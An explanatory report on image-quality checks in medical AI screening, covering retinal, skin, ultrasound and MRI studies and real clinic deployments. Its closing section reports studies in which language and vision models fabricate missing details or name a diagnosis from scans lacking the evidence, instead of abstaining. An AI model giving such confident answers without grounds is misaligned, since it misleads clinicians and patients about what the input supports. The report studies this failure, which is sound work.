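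By this definition, a blurred background is acceptable if the rash is sharp, and the detail a photograph needs depends on the kind of lesion. Whether a photograph counts as good also depends on how comfortable a particular doctor feels making a decision. When three experienced dermatologists labelled photographs for a later test of the software, they agreed on whether a photograph was good or poor in only 70–85% of cases.

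Programs trained on different labels can give the same images quite different quality ratings. In *The German National Cohort*, Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026) ran four free quality programs on 203,493 retinal photographs of 48,460 adults. Five experts also rated 100 of the photographs on a scale from excellent to unusable. The last column below shows how closely each program's ranking of those 100 matched the experts' average rating.

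| Program | What it reports | What the researchers counted as gradable | Share gradable | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundus Image Toolbox | A score from 0 to 1 | 0.25 or above | 76.6% | 0.89 |
| AutoMorph | Good, usable or reject | Good or usable | 75.9% | 0.88 |
| VascX | Good, usable or reject | Good or usable | 74.4% | 0.80 |
| RetiRatey | Separate ratings for the macula, optic disc and vessels | Good or very good for all three | 87.1% | 0.54 |

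The four programs all accepted the same 68.2% of the photographs. RetiRatey accepted 87.1%, so the programs' results must have differed for at least 38,000 photographs. RetiRatey accepted the most, although its rule sounds the strictest because a photograph has to do well in three places. How strict a rule is depends on how readily the program gives high ratings, which the rule's wording doesn't show.

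AutoMorph and VascX were trained on the same labelled collection but gave different results. AutoMorph classified a left-eye photograph taken towards the nose as gradable for 70.1% of participants, compared with 64.9% for VascX.

The experts in this study rated general quality, not whether each photograph would let a doctor rule out a particular disease, so a correlation of 0.89 doesn't show that a program could safely decide which photographs are good enough for retinopathy screening. The test also covered only 100 photographs, and RetiRatey may do better at the region-by-region ratings it was designed for.

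Any of these programs would reject a larger share of older people's photographs. Between 80% and 90% of photographs were gradable among people under 40, compared with about 41% in the oldest group. Staff in this study did not dilate pupils, which tend to shrink with age, and cataracts also become more common. A researcher who kept only the photographs that passed would therefore have a younger sample than the full group of people photographed.

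### Looking good and being usable

Menolotto and Giardini (2022) argue in *The use of datasets of bad quality images* that a rigorous definition of retinal image quality has to refer to the grading task. The Verily Numetric Retinal Camera uses a more general measure. Its quality program estimates how much of the retina is clearly visible, without darkness, overexposure, blur or haze, but does not assess whether a doctor could grade the image.

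*Performance of a Retinal Imaging Camera With On-Device Intelligence for Primary Care* (Silvestrini, Lui and colleagues, 2025) compared the camera's assessments with those of three ophthalmologists on 343 images from 172 people with diabetes.

| | Ophthalmologists could grade it | Ophthalmologists could not grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Program accepted the image | 292 | 1 |
| Program asked for a retake | 30 | 20 |

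The system accepted one bad image, which looked fine but had the optic disc in the wrong place. It much more often rejected usable images. In one example, the image was poor but showed lesions plainly enough for the doctors to grade it.

A murky photograph, like a partly readable heart scan, can show that disease is present but cannot rule it out. If a quality check stops the disease-detection program from running, nobody finds out that the photograph contained a haemorrhage. The system may then ask for a retake, which does little harm, or give "insufficient quality" as the final result for a patient whose photographs already showed a reason for referral.

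A system can avoid this problem by analysing the image anyway and attaching a warning. RetCAD, another program for retinopathy screening, gives each image a quality score from 0 to 100. It marks images scoring below 25 as not analysable and advises referring the patient, but still reports a disease score.

### The software's requirements help define a bad input

IDx-DR requires two photographs of each eye. RetCAD accepts between one and eight per eye and can also assess a single eye. The same set of photographs can therefore be incomplete for IDx-DR and sufficient for RetCAD. A patient who has lost an eye can never supply the four photographs that IDx-DR requires.

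Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, ran IDx-DR and RetCAD on photographs of 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre, where staff did not use dilating drops. Staff could not get any photographs of 98 patients. Another 35 had an incomplete set of photographs, which RetCAD could assess but IDx-DR could not.

The programs' quality checks also gave different results. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 438 patients (25.5%), while RetCAD flagged at least one eye in 120 (about 7%). An ophthalmologist judged the photographs of 1,217 patients readable, which was closer to IDx-DR's 1,145 than to the 1,618 for whom RetCAD gave a score.

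RetCAD may be better at reading poor photographs, or it may just accept more of them. Some evidence supports the second explanation. An ophthalmologist rated the image quality of 260 eyes, and those rated "uninterpretable" had an average RetCAD quality score of 32, above the cutoff of 25. Some of RetCAD's extra results therefore came from photographs that a specialist would have declined to read. Its disease gradings were also less accurate at lower quality scores.

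But RetCAD sometimes rejects photographs that IDx-DR accepts. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2024) examined 779 patients in Polish clinics whose photographs had passed IDx-DR's check. RetCAD rejected the photographs of 21 patients, and the human graders rejected those of two more. The camera operators had used IDx-DR's feedback to decide when to take extra photographs, so they were in effect collecting photographs that suited it. A clinic that switches to a different disease program may also need to change its quality check and its photography.

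### How strict should the check be?

A stricter quality check catches more unreadable images but also causes more unnecessary retakes. In the Verily study, the program caught 20 of the 21 images that the ophthalmologists could not grade. It also asked for retakes of 30 images that they could grade, about 9% of the gradable total.

Silvestrini and colleagues, who work for Verily, consider the extra retakes a minor problem because they are quick. That is reasonable when the patient is sitting at the camera, but the answer depends on what a retake costs and how likely it is to work. Suppose that an image has probability p of being unreadable, that a retake would fix an unreadable image with probability s, that the retake costs c, and that letting an unreadable image through costs L. The retake is worth requesting when the expected saving, p × s × L, is greater than c, or

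**p > c ÷ (s × L)**

For example, suppose that a retake takes 2 minutes and that an unreadable image wastes an hour on a new appointment. If retakes work 70% of the time, one is worth requesting whenever the chance that the image is unreadable exceeds about 5%. If they work only 10% of the time, as on the third attempt in the IDx-DR trial, that chance has to exceed 33%. Drops that take 30 minutes and work 70% of the time are worth giving only if the chance exceeds 71%.

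The best cutoff therefore changes during a single examination, as the cheap remedies run out. The Verily camera uses a fixed one.

The calculation also holds only if whoever receives an unreadable image notices the problem. An ophthalmologist usually will, and then the only loss is time. A program that detects disease may grade the image anyway, and the patient may go home with a wrong result. Strict quality checks are therefore more justified when no person reads the images.

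Vodrahalli and colleagues chose a cutoff for skin photographs taken at home that would catch as many poor photographs as possible without asking patients for too many retakes. They then adjusted it by hand using photographs from the clinic where they planned to test the software, because those differed from the training photographs. The cutoff may need to be adjusted again for other clinics.

### Helping people take better images

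Some systems guide the operator while they look for the right view. This is especially useful in heart ultrasound, where a small movement of the probe can take the heart out of view. HeartFocus, made by the French company DESKi, shows the probe's current position as an oval on the screen and the target position as an arrow. When the picture is good enough for diagnosis, the software records it automatically.

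Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, tested the software with eight nurses who had never used ultrasound. The nurses had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients each. They then examined 240 patients with the software, and experts examined the same patients without it. Five cardiologists judged the recordings without knowing who had made them.

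All 240 of the nurses' examinations were good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the size of the right ventricle, and whether there was significant fluid around the heart. Only 78.3% were good enough to assess the width of the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body, compared with 98.3% of the experts' examinations. A single rating for each examination would have hidden that difference.

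The cardiologists considered 99.7% of the automatically recorded clips good enough for diagnosis, so the software's approval was a reliable sign of quality. When the software could not find a good enough clip, the nurse could save the best one so far, and the cardiologists considered 93.9% of those good enough. They considered 40.5% of the manually recorded clips good enough. The nurses probably resorted to manual recording with the most difficult views, so the lower percentage doesn't show that manual recording makes clips worse.

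The trial had no group of novices working without the software, so it can't show how much of the success came from the guidance rather than the training. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant* (2026) compares novices with and without AI assistance on a view of the upper right abdomen. The assistance did not significantly improve the images, and it raised the novices' median recording time from 53 to 85 seconds. Results for the heart also vary. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (2026), staff in rural and remote communities used AI guidance to scan 181 people. They got diagnostic-quality images in 72% of views from beside the breastbone and 55% of views from the tip of the heart.

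TrueImage, by contrast, responds only after the patient has submitted a photograph. In the pilot study, 98 patients at two Stanford clinics photographed their own skin problems with a phone. If the software rejected a photograph, it gave a reason, and the patient could try again, up to four attempts in all. On average, patients took 1.7 photographs and spent an extra 30 seconds.

Dermatologists rated the first photograph as poor for about 34 of the 98 patients. The paper's results section reports that this number fell by 56%, which would leave about 15. The abstract gives a reduction of 68%, perhaps because it excludes the 13 patients whose photographs the software never accepted. The study had no comparison group, and some patients would have taken a better second photograph if the software had told them only to try again. The patients also had good clinic lighting, which they might not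 have at home.

The software gave a reason for each rejection but no instructions, so a patient might read that a photograph was blurred without knowing how to focus the phone. In the pilot, it was also better at recognising blur (AUC 0.84) than bad lighting (AUC 0.70), so some patients may have moved to a brighter room when they needed to hold the phone still.

Better images don't guarantee better diagnoses. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) makes this point about Caption Guidance, an earlier ultrasound system. The system's main trial measured whether experts found the images adequate, not whether the resulting diagnoses were right. The HeartFocus and TrueImage studies have the same limitation.

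In *Teledermatology Diagnostic Accuracy*, Saade and colleagues (2025) collected three sets of skin photographs from each of 360 patients and compared remote diagnoses with those made in person. The diagnoses matched for 79% of patients when the patients took the photographs unaided, 84% when they had brief training first, and 87% when a resident took them. Better photographs improved agreement, but many of the 13% of cases that still differed may have needed touch, a medical history or a biopsy, which a quality check on a photograph cannot provide.

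### Can general-purpose AI models judge medical image quality?

A vision-language model could in principle do more than a fixed quality program by describing the fault in ordinary words and explaining how it affects the diagnosis. In *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models with 2,600 questions about MRI and CT scans, endoscopy, tissue slides and retinal photographs. The questions covered whether an image had a given fault, which fault it had and how severe it was.

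| | Whether there is a fault | Which fault | How severe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 82.3% | 60.5% | 58.3% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.4% | 68.0% | 67.9% | 66.6% |
| People without expertise | 67.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 28.5% | 33.3% | 37.9% |

GPT-5 had the best overall score and came fairly close to the experts at detecting that an image was faulty, but it was much weaker at identifying what was wrong. The newer GPT-5.4 was better than GPT-5 at identifying faults but worse at detecting them. A quality gate needs both abilities because it has to reject the right images and then give advice that fixes the problem. Models built for medicine did worse than the leading general ones.

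The models were least accurate on images with mild faults, averaging 56%, compared with 67% on severe faults and 72% on images with no fault. This is a weakness for a quality gate, because borderline images are harder to judge than badly damaged ones. The models had no special training for the task, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap with experts may now be smaller.

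Training a model for one specific decision may work better. In *Toward Vision Language Model-based Assessment of Clinical Quality and Usability*, Kundu, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) studied heart MRI scans that doctors use to plan ablation, a treatment that destroys small areas of heart tissue to correct an irregular rhythm. They trained four small vision-language models to rate noise, motion, the clarity of the left atrium's wall, and two other features of each scan. A second language model then decided whether the scan was usable. Under its instructions, a scan with poor boundaries was unusable even if it had little noise, but noise alone did not make a scan unusable, because a doctor can still plan the treatment from a grainy scan if the boundaries are clear.

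The best model matched the radiologist's rating exactly 65% of the time, on average across the five features. With a different model's ratings, the final decision about usability matched the radiologist's every time. A system can evidently get some ratings wrong and still make the right decision. But the test set had only about 12 images from four patients, all rated by a single radiologist, and the researchers based the rules for usability on that radiologist's ratings. The perfect score therefore shows that the approach is feasible, but it is weak evidence of how the approach would perform with other patients or another radiologist.

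## What happens when clinics use these quality checks?

In the trial that led to IDx-DR's authorisation, 96% of people got a disease result, but some needed dilating drops and up to six attempts. Many clinics can't offer that. They may be too busy for retakes, or unwilling to dilate pupils without an eye doctor on site, because the drops rarely cause a dangerous rise in eye pressure.

### A strict check in Germany

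Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the software without using drops to dilate patients' pupils. Between February 2020 and November 2021, trained assistants photographed the eyes of 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. If the software rejected a set of photographs, the assistants could not retake them. Ophthalmologists later graded the same photographs without knowing the software's result. Ophthalmologists also examined nearly all the patients' eyes directly, through dilated pupils, and this examination served as the reference standard.

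| Outcome | Patients | Average age | Average pupil width |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software gave a result | 555 (63.4%) | 46.4 | 4.28 mm |
| The software rejected the photographs | 228 (26.1%) | 61.0 | 3.49 mm |
| Staff could not get a full set of photographs | 92 (10.5%) | 63.9 | 2.65 mm |

Of the German patients, 63% got a result, almost the same as the 62% who succeeded on their first undilated attempt in the American trial. The match may be partly luck, because the German patients were in hospital and many had already had laser treatment for advanced eye disease. Still, it suggests that retakes and dilating drops account for most of the difference between 63% and 96%.

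Staff measured pupils in only 141 patients, but the effect of pupil size was large. The software gave a result for just 32% of those with pupils narrower than 3 mm. It also rejected the photographs of 61% of the 18 patients with a recorded cataract obscuring the right retina. Hunfeld and colleagues examined each factor separately, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the age effect comes from small pupils and cataracts.

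Practice helped the operators. On a medical student's first day with the camera, the software rejected 46.9% of the photographs. By the fourth day it rejected none, and the average time per patient had fallen from 219 seconds to 137. The pandemic then kept the student away for 196 days, and when the student returned, the software rejected 18.8%. The student photographed only 86 patients in all, so each day's figure depends on a few patients.

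The two nurses who took most of the photographs had similar rejection rates, 26.4% and 23.6%, but one could not get a full set from 15.8% of patients and the other from only 3.3%. This gap doesn't necessarily reflect skill, because the nurses photographed different people and the hospital used two models of camera. One model failed to produce a full set for 40% of the 47 patients photographed with it.

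The software and the ophthalmologists mostly agreed about which photographs were readable. The ophthalmologists could read 5.1% of the photographs even though the software had rejected them, and could not read another 2.8% that it had accepted. Roughly four in five of the rejected sets were also unreadable to an ophthalmologist. By the better-reader test, most of the patients with rejected sets had inadequate photographs, so a stronger model would probably have helped few of them.

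Leaving out the patients without a result makes the software look more accurate. Its grade matched the reference examination for 54.2% of the patients who got a result, but for only 34.2% of everyone examined. Among patients with a result, the grade was too severe for 41.0% and too mild for 4.8%, so an unnecessary referral was much more likely than a missed disease.

### A lenient check in India

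At a community health centre in Moga, a district of Punjab, a different program accepted almost every photograph. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) chose it as the best of three commercial programs after testing them on 250 patients elsewhere in northern India. In Moga, an optometrist photographed 686 eyes of 343 patients without using drops to dilate their pupils. Human graders considered 50 of the eyes ungradable, but the software flagged only 4 of them. It flagged none of the 21 ungradable eyes that had cataracts.

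| | Karlsburg | Moga |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed | 783 patients | 686 eyes |
| Software rejected the photographs | 29% | 0.6% |
| Software rejected them, but human graders could read them | 5.1% | None |
| Software accepted them, but human graders could not read them | 2.8% | 6.7% |

In Moga, the software's readability results matched the graders' for 640 of the 686 eyes, or 93%. A program that accepted every photograph would have matched them for 636, only four fewer.

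The software is unlikely to have been able to read photographs that the graders couldn't, because it missed at least a third of the retinopathy in photographs that they could read. Duggal and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for retinopathy of any severity, but they appear to have swapped the two figures. The graders found retinopathy in 189 eyes and the software found it in only 124, so it can't have caught more than 66% of the cases.

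The software did even worse on macular oedema, missing it in 25 of the 34 eyes where graders found it. The graders identified it from fatty deposits they could see in the same photographs, so these misses are a clear example of model limitation, and better photographs would not have been the obvious remedy.

One of the rejected candidates had a more extreme version of the same problem. In the earlier comparison, it accepted all 500 eyes and reported retinopathy in 89% of them, while the graders found it in about 27%. A program that never declines may have no working way to recognise a photograph it can't read.

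The strict check and the lenient one cause different problems. In Karlsburg, more than a third of the patients left without a result, which was inconvenient, but everyone knew about it and someone could arrange another examination. In Moga, the 46 unreadable eyes got a disease result like all the others, and the clinic had no sign that anything was wrong. A rejection might also have sent the patients with cataracts to an eye doctor, who could have treated them.

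Clinics can also reduce the number of bad photographs. According to Duggal and colleagues, uncontrolled lighting and power problems at one stage made 26% of the images ungradable. The team sealed the windows of the examination room and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so that their pupils widened without drops. It also adjusted the seating and reinforced the equipment. The share of gradable images rose to 95.6%. Because the team made several changes together while the optometrist was gaining experience, we can't tell what helped most.

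### Clear photographs that miss the disease

A photograph can correctly pass a strict quality check and still not show disease that is present in the eye. The best evidence for this comes from a trial of LumineticsGo, a version of IDx-DR for a handheld camera. The camera costs less than a tabletop model and is easier to use, but it takes only one photograph of each eye, with lower contrast and a narrower view.

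Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, enrolled 626 people with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with diabetic eye disease, at eight American primary care sites. The software's maker funded the trial. Staff with two hours of training took the photographs, using retakes and eye drops as in the original IDx-DR trial. Certified photographers then took wide-area stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes and cross-sectional scans of the central retina. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin used these much better images to decide which eyes were diseased.

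The software gave a result for 90.6% of eyes. Among those, it detected 79.6% of the eyes with macular oedema or with retinopathy advanced enough to need closer follow-up. In a worst-case analysis that counted every eye without a result as an error, sensitivity fell from 79.6% to 64.5% (220 of 341 eyes) and specificity from 88.4% to 83.9%. Patients were safer than the worst case implies, because the software told anyone with an unreadable eye to see an eye specialist.

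The unreadable eyes don't seem to explain the whole fall in sensitivity. The eyes with a result included 311 diseased ones, and the worst case added only 30 more. Counting those 30 as misses would lower sensitivity from 79.6% to about 73%. The rest of the fall probably comes from the method of calculation, since a statistical resampling procedure produced the main figure, while the worst-case figure appears to be a plain count.

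Sixty of the eyes with a result had vision-threatening disease, and the software missed 14 of them. The Wisconsin experts had also graded the handheld photographs, without looking at the better images, and they missed the same 14 eyes and nine more.

The better-reader test shows fairly clearly that the photographs the software used were inadequate, even though they passed the quality check. Experts could not find the disease in those photographs, but they could find it in better images of the same eyes. Abràmoff and colleagues explain that the lesions lay mainly outside the part of the retina that the camera covers.

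This is probably not the only reason. Twelve of the 14 eyes counted as diseased because of macular oedema. The camera's view includes the central retina, so some of these photographs may have lacked depth information, which a wider view would not have provided. The researchers reported that none of the 14 eyes had symptoms of vision loss or qualified for immediate treatment.

A typical quality check could not have caught either problem. If the operator follows the instructions, the photograph covers the area that the camera's protocol requires, and the check cannot detect anything outside the photograph. Pathologists face the same difficulty when a biopsy needle misses the nodule.

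Experts' failure to see a disease in a photograph doesn't prove that the photograph shows no sign of it, though. Across all the diseased eyes in the handheld trial, the software was more sensitive than the experts reading the same photographs (79.6% against 67.2%), so it must have found some disease that they overlooked. Part of its advantage came from labelling more eyes as diseased, including healthy ones, so its specificity was lower (88.4% against 99.8%). Both the experts and the software missed the disease in the 14 eyes, which makes missing information a more likely explanation than if only one of them had missed it.

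Whether a study can detect this problem depends on its reference standard. When the researchers compared the software with the experts' reading of the handheld photographs, its sensitivity was 97.3%. With only those photographs, they would have concluded that the software missed about 3% of the disease, but the better images showed that it missed about 20%. The graders in Moga had only the photographs that the software used, so they would have counted any disease outside the frame as absent.

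The Karlsburg patients had a direct eye examination, and their results support the same conclusion. The software graded 26 patients more mildly than the direct examination did. For 23 of them, an ophthalmologist who graded the photographs also chose too mild a grade. Hunfeld and colleagues suggest that some of the damage lay outside the photographs. For 10 of the 26, however, the software's grade matched the patient's healthier eye. The software gives one grade per patient, so it may have missed or undergraded the worse eye in some of these cases.

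### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Some of the earliest evidence about how staff respond to rejections comes from Thailand. At the time, the country had about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's software was meant to give a result within ten minutes.

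For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 clinics. They found that the software required a level of image quality that clinics with limited resources struggled to supply. MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* adds that nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images.

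A rejection meant the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses found this frustrating, especially when they thought the rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing photographs to get a result. Editing adds no information about the eye but may get an inadequate photograph past the check.

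*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers responded by changing the rules. Eye specialists began to review the rejected photographs alongside the patients' medical records, instead of the clinic referring all those patients automatically. This spared some patients a journey, a day's missed work and the worry that they might have an eye disease. It also put the better-reader test into practice, since a patient doesn't need to travel for a photograph that the specialist can read but the software couldn't.

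A larger study ran in the Thai screening programme from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software was used on 7,651 patients at nine sites, with regional retina specialists checking every image. For vision-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. Specificity was almost identical, at 95.4% for the software and 95.5% for the specialists.

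The clinics referred 2,412 of the patients (31.5%) for signs of disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025), a review of 18 studies, notes that the software classified more images as ungradable than the specialists did. The specialists judged that only 64% of the referred images they assessed needed referral, and a separate panel put the figure at 58%. These figures support the nurses' suspicion that some of the follow-up appointments were unnecessary.

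That doesn't show whether the software or the specialists judged image quality better. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that software might judge ungradable images more objectively than people working under time pressure, but that the Thai study did not prove it. Human judgments vary. In an American programme described in *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, the share of images that readers called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%.

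### Who gets rejected?

In each of these settings, people without a result differ from people with one, most consistently in age. In the handheld trial, 16% of participants aged 65 or over lacked a complete result, compared with 6% of those under 65.

The link between missing photographs and eye disease depends on which patients the clinic screens. A missing photograph is a warning sign among patients like those in Karlsburg, where staff failed to get a full set from 10.5% of all patients, but from 37% of the 63 with severe retinopathy in the left eye and 34% of the 97 who had received laser treatment in that eye.

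The handheld trial enrolled only people with no known eye disease, and the pattern was much weaker. Based on its counts, about 31% of eyes without a result were diseased, compared with 29% of eyes with one. Results from routine screening are similar. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a study of a US programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives, followed 799 patients with ungradable images who later had a dilated examination. About 6% had severe or proliferative retinopathy or macular oedema, and the researchers concluded that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common than in other patients. Milder retinopathy may have been more common.

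*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports the next screening results for 3,567 people whose first photographs were ungradable. At that screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some and 28.4% still had ungradable photographs. These results can't show how many people in the last group had retinopathy, which is a serious gap if the cataracts that spoil the photographs also make the retina hard to examine.

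These differences affect published accuracy whenever researchers leave out people without a result. Some exclusions happen before the study begins. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues excluded anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph, along with people already diagnosed with serious retinopathy or treated by laser. That is a reasonable way to study the software on its own, but such a study might never have enrolled the 92 Karlsburg patients without a full set of photographs, and then even a worst-case analysis could not have included them.

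Leaving out patients without a result can also make the software look fairer than it is. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity by sex, race or ethnicity, but they compared only patients who got a result. Suppose the software catches 80% of disease in both younger and older people when it gives a result, and patients without a result are as likely as others to have the disease. With the trial's rates of missing results, it would catch about 75% of all disease in people under 65 and about 67% in older people. A comparison restricted to patients with results would not show this difference.

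If the clinic refers everyone without a result, disease in older patients is less likely to go undetected, but older patients also make more of the unnecessary journeys. In the handheld trial, incomplete results were also more common among Black participants (12%) than among others (8%), but only 13 Black participants had incomplete results, so the difference could easily be chance.

Rejection rates also depend on the clinic. A dim room, an inexperienced operator or an unreliable power supply leads to more rejections, so patients at poorly equipped clinics are less likely to get a result from the same software. These clinics often have the fewest specialists to take over when the software gives no result. Loosening the check would make rejection rates more equal, but as Moga shows, it could do so by giving more people unreliable results.

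### When should a clinic refer everyone the software rejects?

There is a good safety argument for automatic referral, because an unreadable photograph doesn't show that the eye is healthy. A specialist may also find a problem other than retinopathy. For example, a cataract can ruin the photograph and may itself be a reason to see an eye doctor. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites an estimate that half of patients with ungradable images have a significant eye problem.

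The drawback of referring everyone without a result is the number of referrals. In Karlsburg, the software diagnosed moderate or severe retinopathy in 152 patients, and referring those without a result would have added another 320. An ophthalmologist is available at that hospital only once a week, and most of the appointments would have gone to patients without a result.

Drops reduce this burden a good deal. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, two physicians graded photographs from a handheld camera, and every ungradable photograph counted as a referral. Drops raised specificity from 70% to 89% for one physician and from 76% to 92% for the other. This means they prevented more than half of the unnecessary referrals, while sensitivity barely changed.

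Hunfeld and colleagues avoided drops because of the risk of acute glaucoma, but they cite a study of 6,760 people in Rotterdam in which two had this reaction. A clinic still needs a plan for treating it, but a risk of about 3 in 10,000 seems small when the alternative is sending a third of patients away without a result.

Retaking poor images during the same visit also helps people who would never attend a later appointment. In the original IDx-DR trial, drops and further attempts produced usable images for 85% of the people whose imaging had failed without them. Attendance at referral appointments is usually much lower. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) combined six studies and found that patients were more likely to attend follow-up when software had assessed their eyes, probably because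 they got the result immediately. In a randomised trial in Rwanda, however, about half of the patients still didn't attend, even though the software raised attendance from 40% to 51%.

Asking a specialist to review the rejected photographs remotely, as the Thai team did, helps most where the software rejects photographs that specialists can read. It would have helped less in Karlsburg, where the ophthalmologists could read only about 40 of the 228 rejected sets. The other patients would have needed new photographs or an examination anyway.

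Automatic referral is therefore a reasonable last step, after retakes, drops and perhaps a remote review have failed. The handheld trial used it in roughly this way, though without the remote review. It is also a reasonable first step for patients with a known cataract that has spoiled earlier photographs, because another photograph is unlikely to be useful, and for patients with a history of advanced retinopathy, because they are likely to have disease. When staff in the Scottish programme can't get satisfactory photographs, the patient goes directly to an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye.

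Referral is a poor first response when a middle-aged patient has no known eye disease and one badly lit photograph. The patient might lose a day's work over a problem that closing the blinds and retaking the photograph could have fixed.

A referral also helps only if the patient has somewhere to go for eye care. In Moga, Duggal and colleagues tried to contact 64 patients they had referred a month earlier, mostly for signs of disease. They reached 28, of whom only 9 had followed the advice. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. Of those 9, 5 had travelled to facilities with no eye care services.

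## Do language and vision models know why they cannot answer?

Eye-screening software can use a separate program to check each photograph. Chatbots usually have no such program, so the model that answers a question also has to detect when the question can't be answered. A chatbot can describe the problem in ordinary words, which a fixed error message can't do, but the description helps only if the model has detected the problem and names the right cause.

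### Do models notice missing information?

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions and measured how often each model abstained when it should have. Results ranged from near perfect, on questions whose answers nobody knows, to near zero, on a set of medical questions. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Models trained to reason at length did worse. Two of them abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. The reasoning models often made up missing details and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. The study included GPT-4o and o1, which are now old, so its scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

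A more recent experiment tested whether models that read images notice when the important images are missing. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, used brain MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a tumour that had spread from elsewhere in the body. Tissue tests had confirmed every diagnosis. The models saw each scan as a series of slices and were told to name one of the two tumour types, or to answer "unsure" if the images were ambiguous or insufficient.

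The researchers then removed every slice that showed any tumour or surrounding swelling, and asked again. They did this for contrast-enhanced T1 scans, in which an injected dye highlights active tumour, and for T2 scans, which are sensitive to water and show swelling well.

| Model | Type of scan | Named a tumour type from the complete scan | Named a tumour type without the tumour slices |
|---|---|---|---|
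| Gemini 2.5 Pro | T1 with contrast | 100% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | T2 | 90.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | T1 with contrast | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | T2 | 91.1% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | T1 with contrast | 96.7% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | T2 | 71.1% | 1.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | T1 with contrast | 97.7% | 76.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | T2 | 65.6% | 27.8% |

A neuroradiologist who looked at 30 of the shortened scans chose "unsure" for all of them and judged that none contained enough evidence for a diagnosis, so these scans were inadequate inputs by the better-reader test.

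Every model abstained more often when the tumour slices were removed, but most still named a tumour type far too often. MedGemma, the only one of the four built for medicine, had the worst result on both types of scan. Its answers also depended heavily on irrelevant details. When the researchers swapped the order in which the instructions listed the two tumour types, it changed its answer for 67.8% of the complete T2 scans.

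Some of the unjustified diagnoses came from a tendency to answer rather than abstain. When told more explicitly to choose "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5.4 abstained on 80.0% of the shortened T1 scans, up from 73.3%, and on 97.8% of the shortened T2 scans, up from 90.0%. Its behaviour on complete scans hardly changed.

Even a correct "unsure" didn't show why the model couldn't answer. Qwen3-VL gave that answer for 89 of the 90 shortened T2 scans, but also for 26 of the 90 complete ones. Simpler programs that used experts' tumour outlines identified the type correctly in 78% to 79% of the complete T2 scans, so many of those scans contained useful evidence. A doctor who saw only "unsure" would not know whether to look for missing images or ask a specialist.

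### Can a model tell from what it sees?

For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), Wu, Zhou and colleagues asked 50 people to watch videos filmed inside buildings and write questions for a household robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% were unclear or lacked necessary information. The team built a test with 1,636 questions that a robot should decline and the same number that it could answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the six models tested, declined 42.8% of the questions it should have declined, while people declined 91.2%.

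| Why the robot should decline | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro declined | People declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video lacks the information | Who put the vase on the table? | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| The robot would have to touch something | What is inside the closed box? | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| The question assumes something false | What is the teddy bear on the bed made of? (There is no bear.) | 39.7% | 94.2% |
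| The answer is a matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| The question could refer to several things | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 4.4% | 88.6% |

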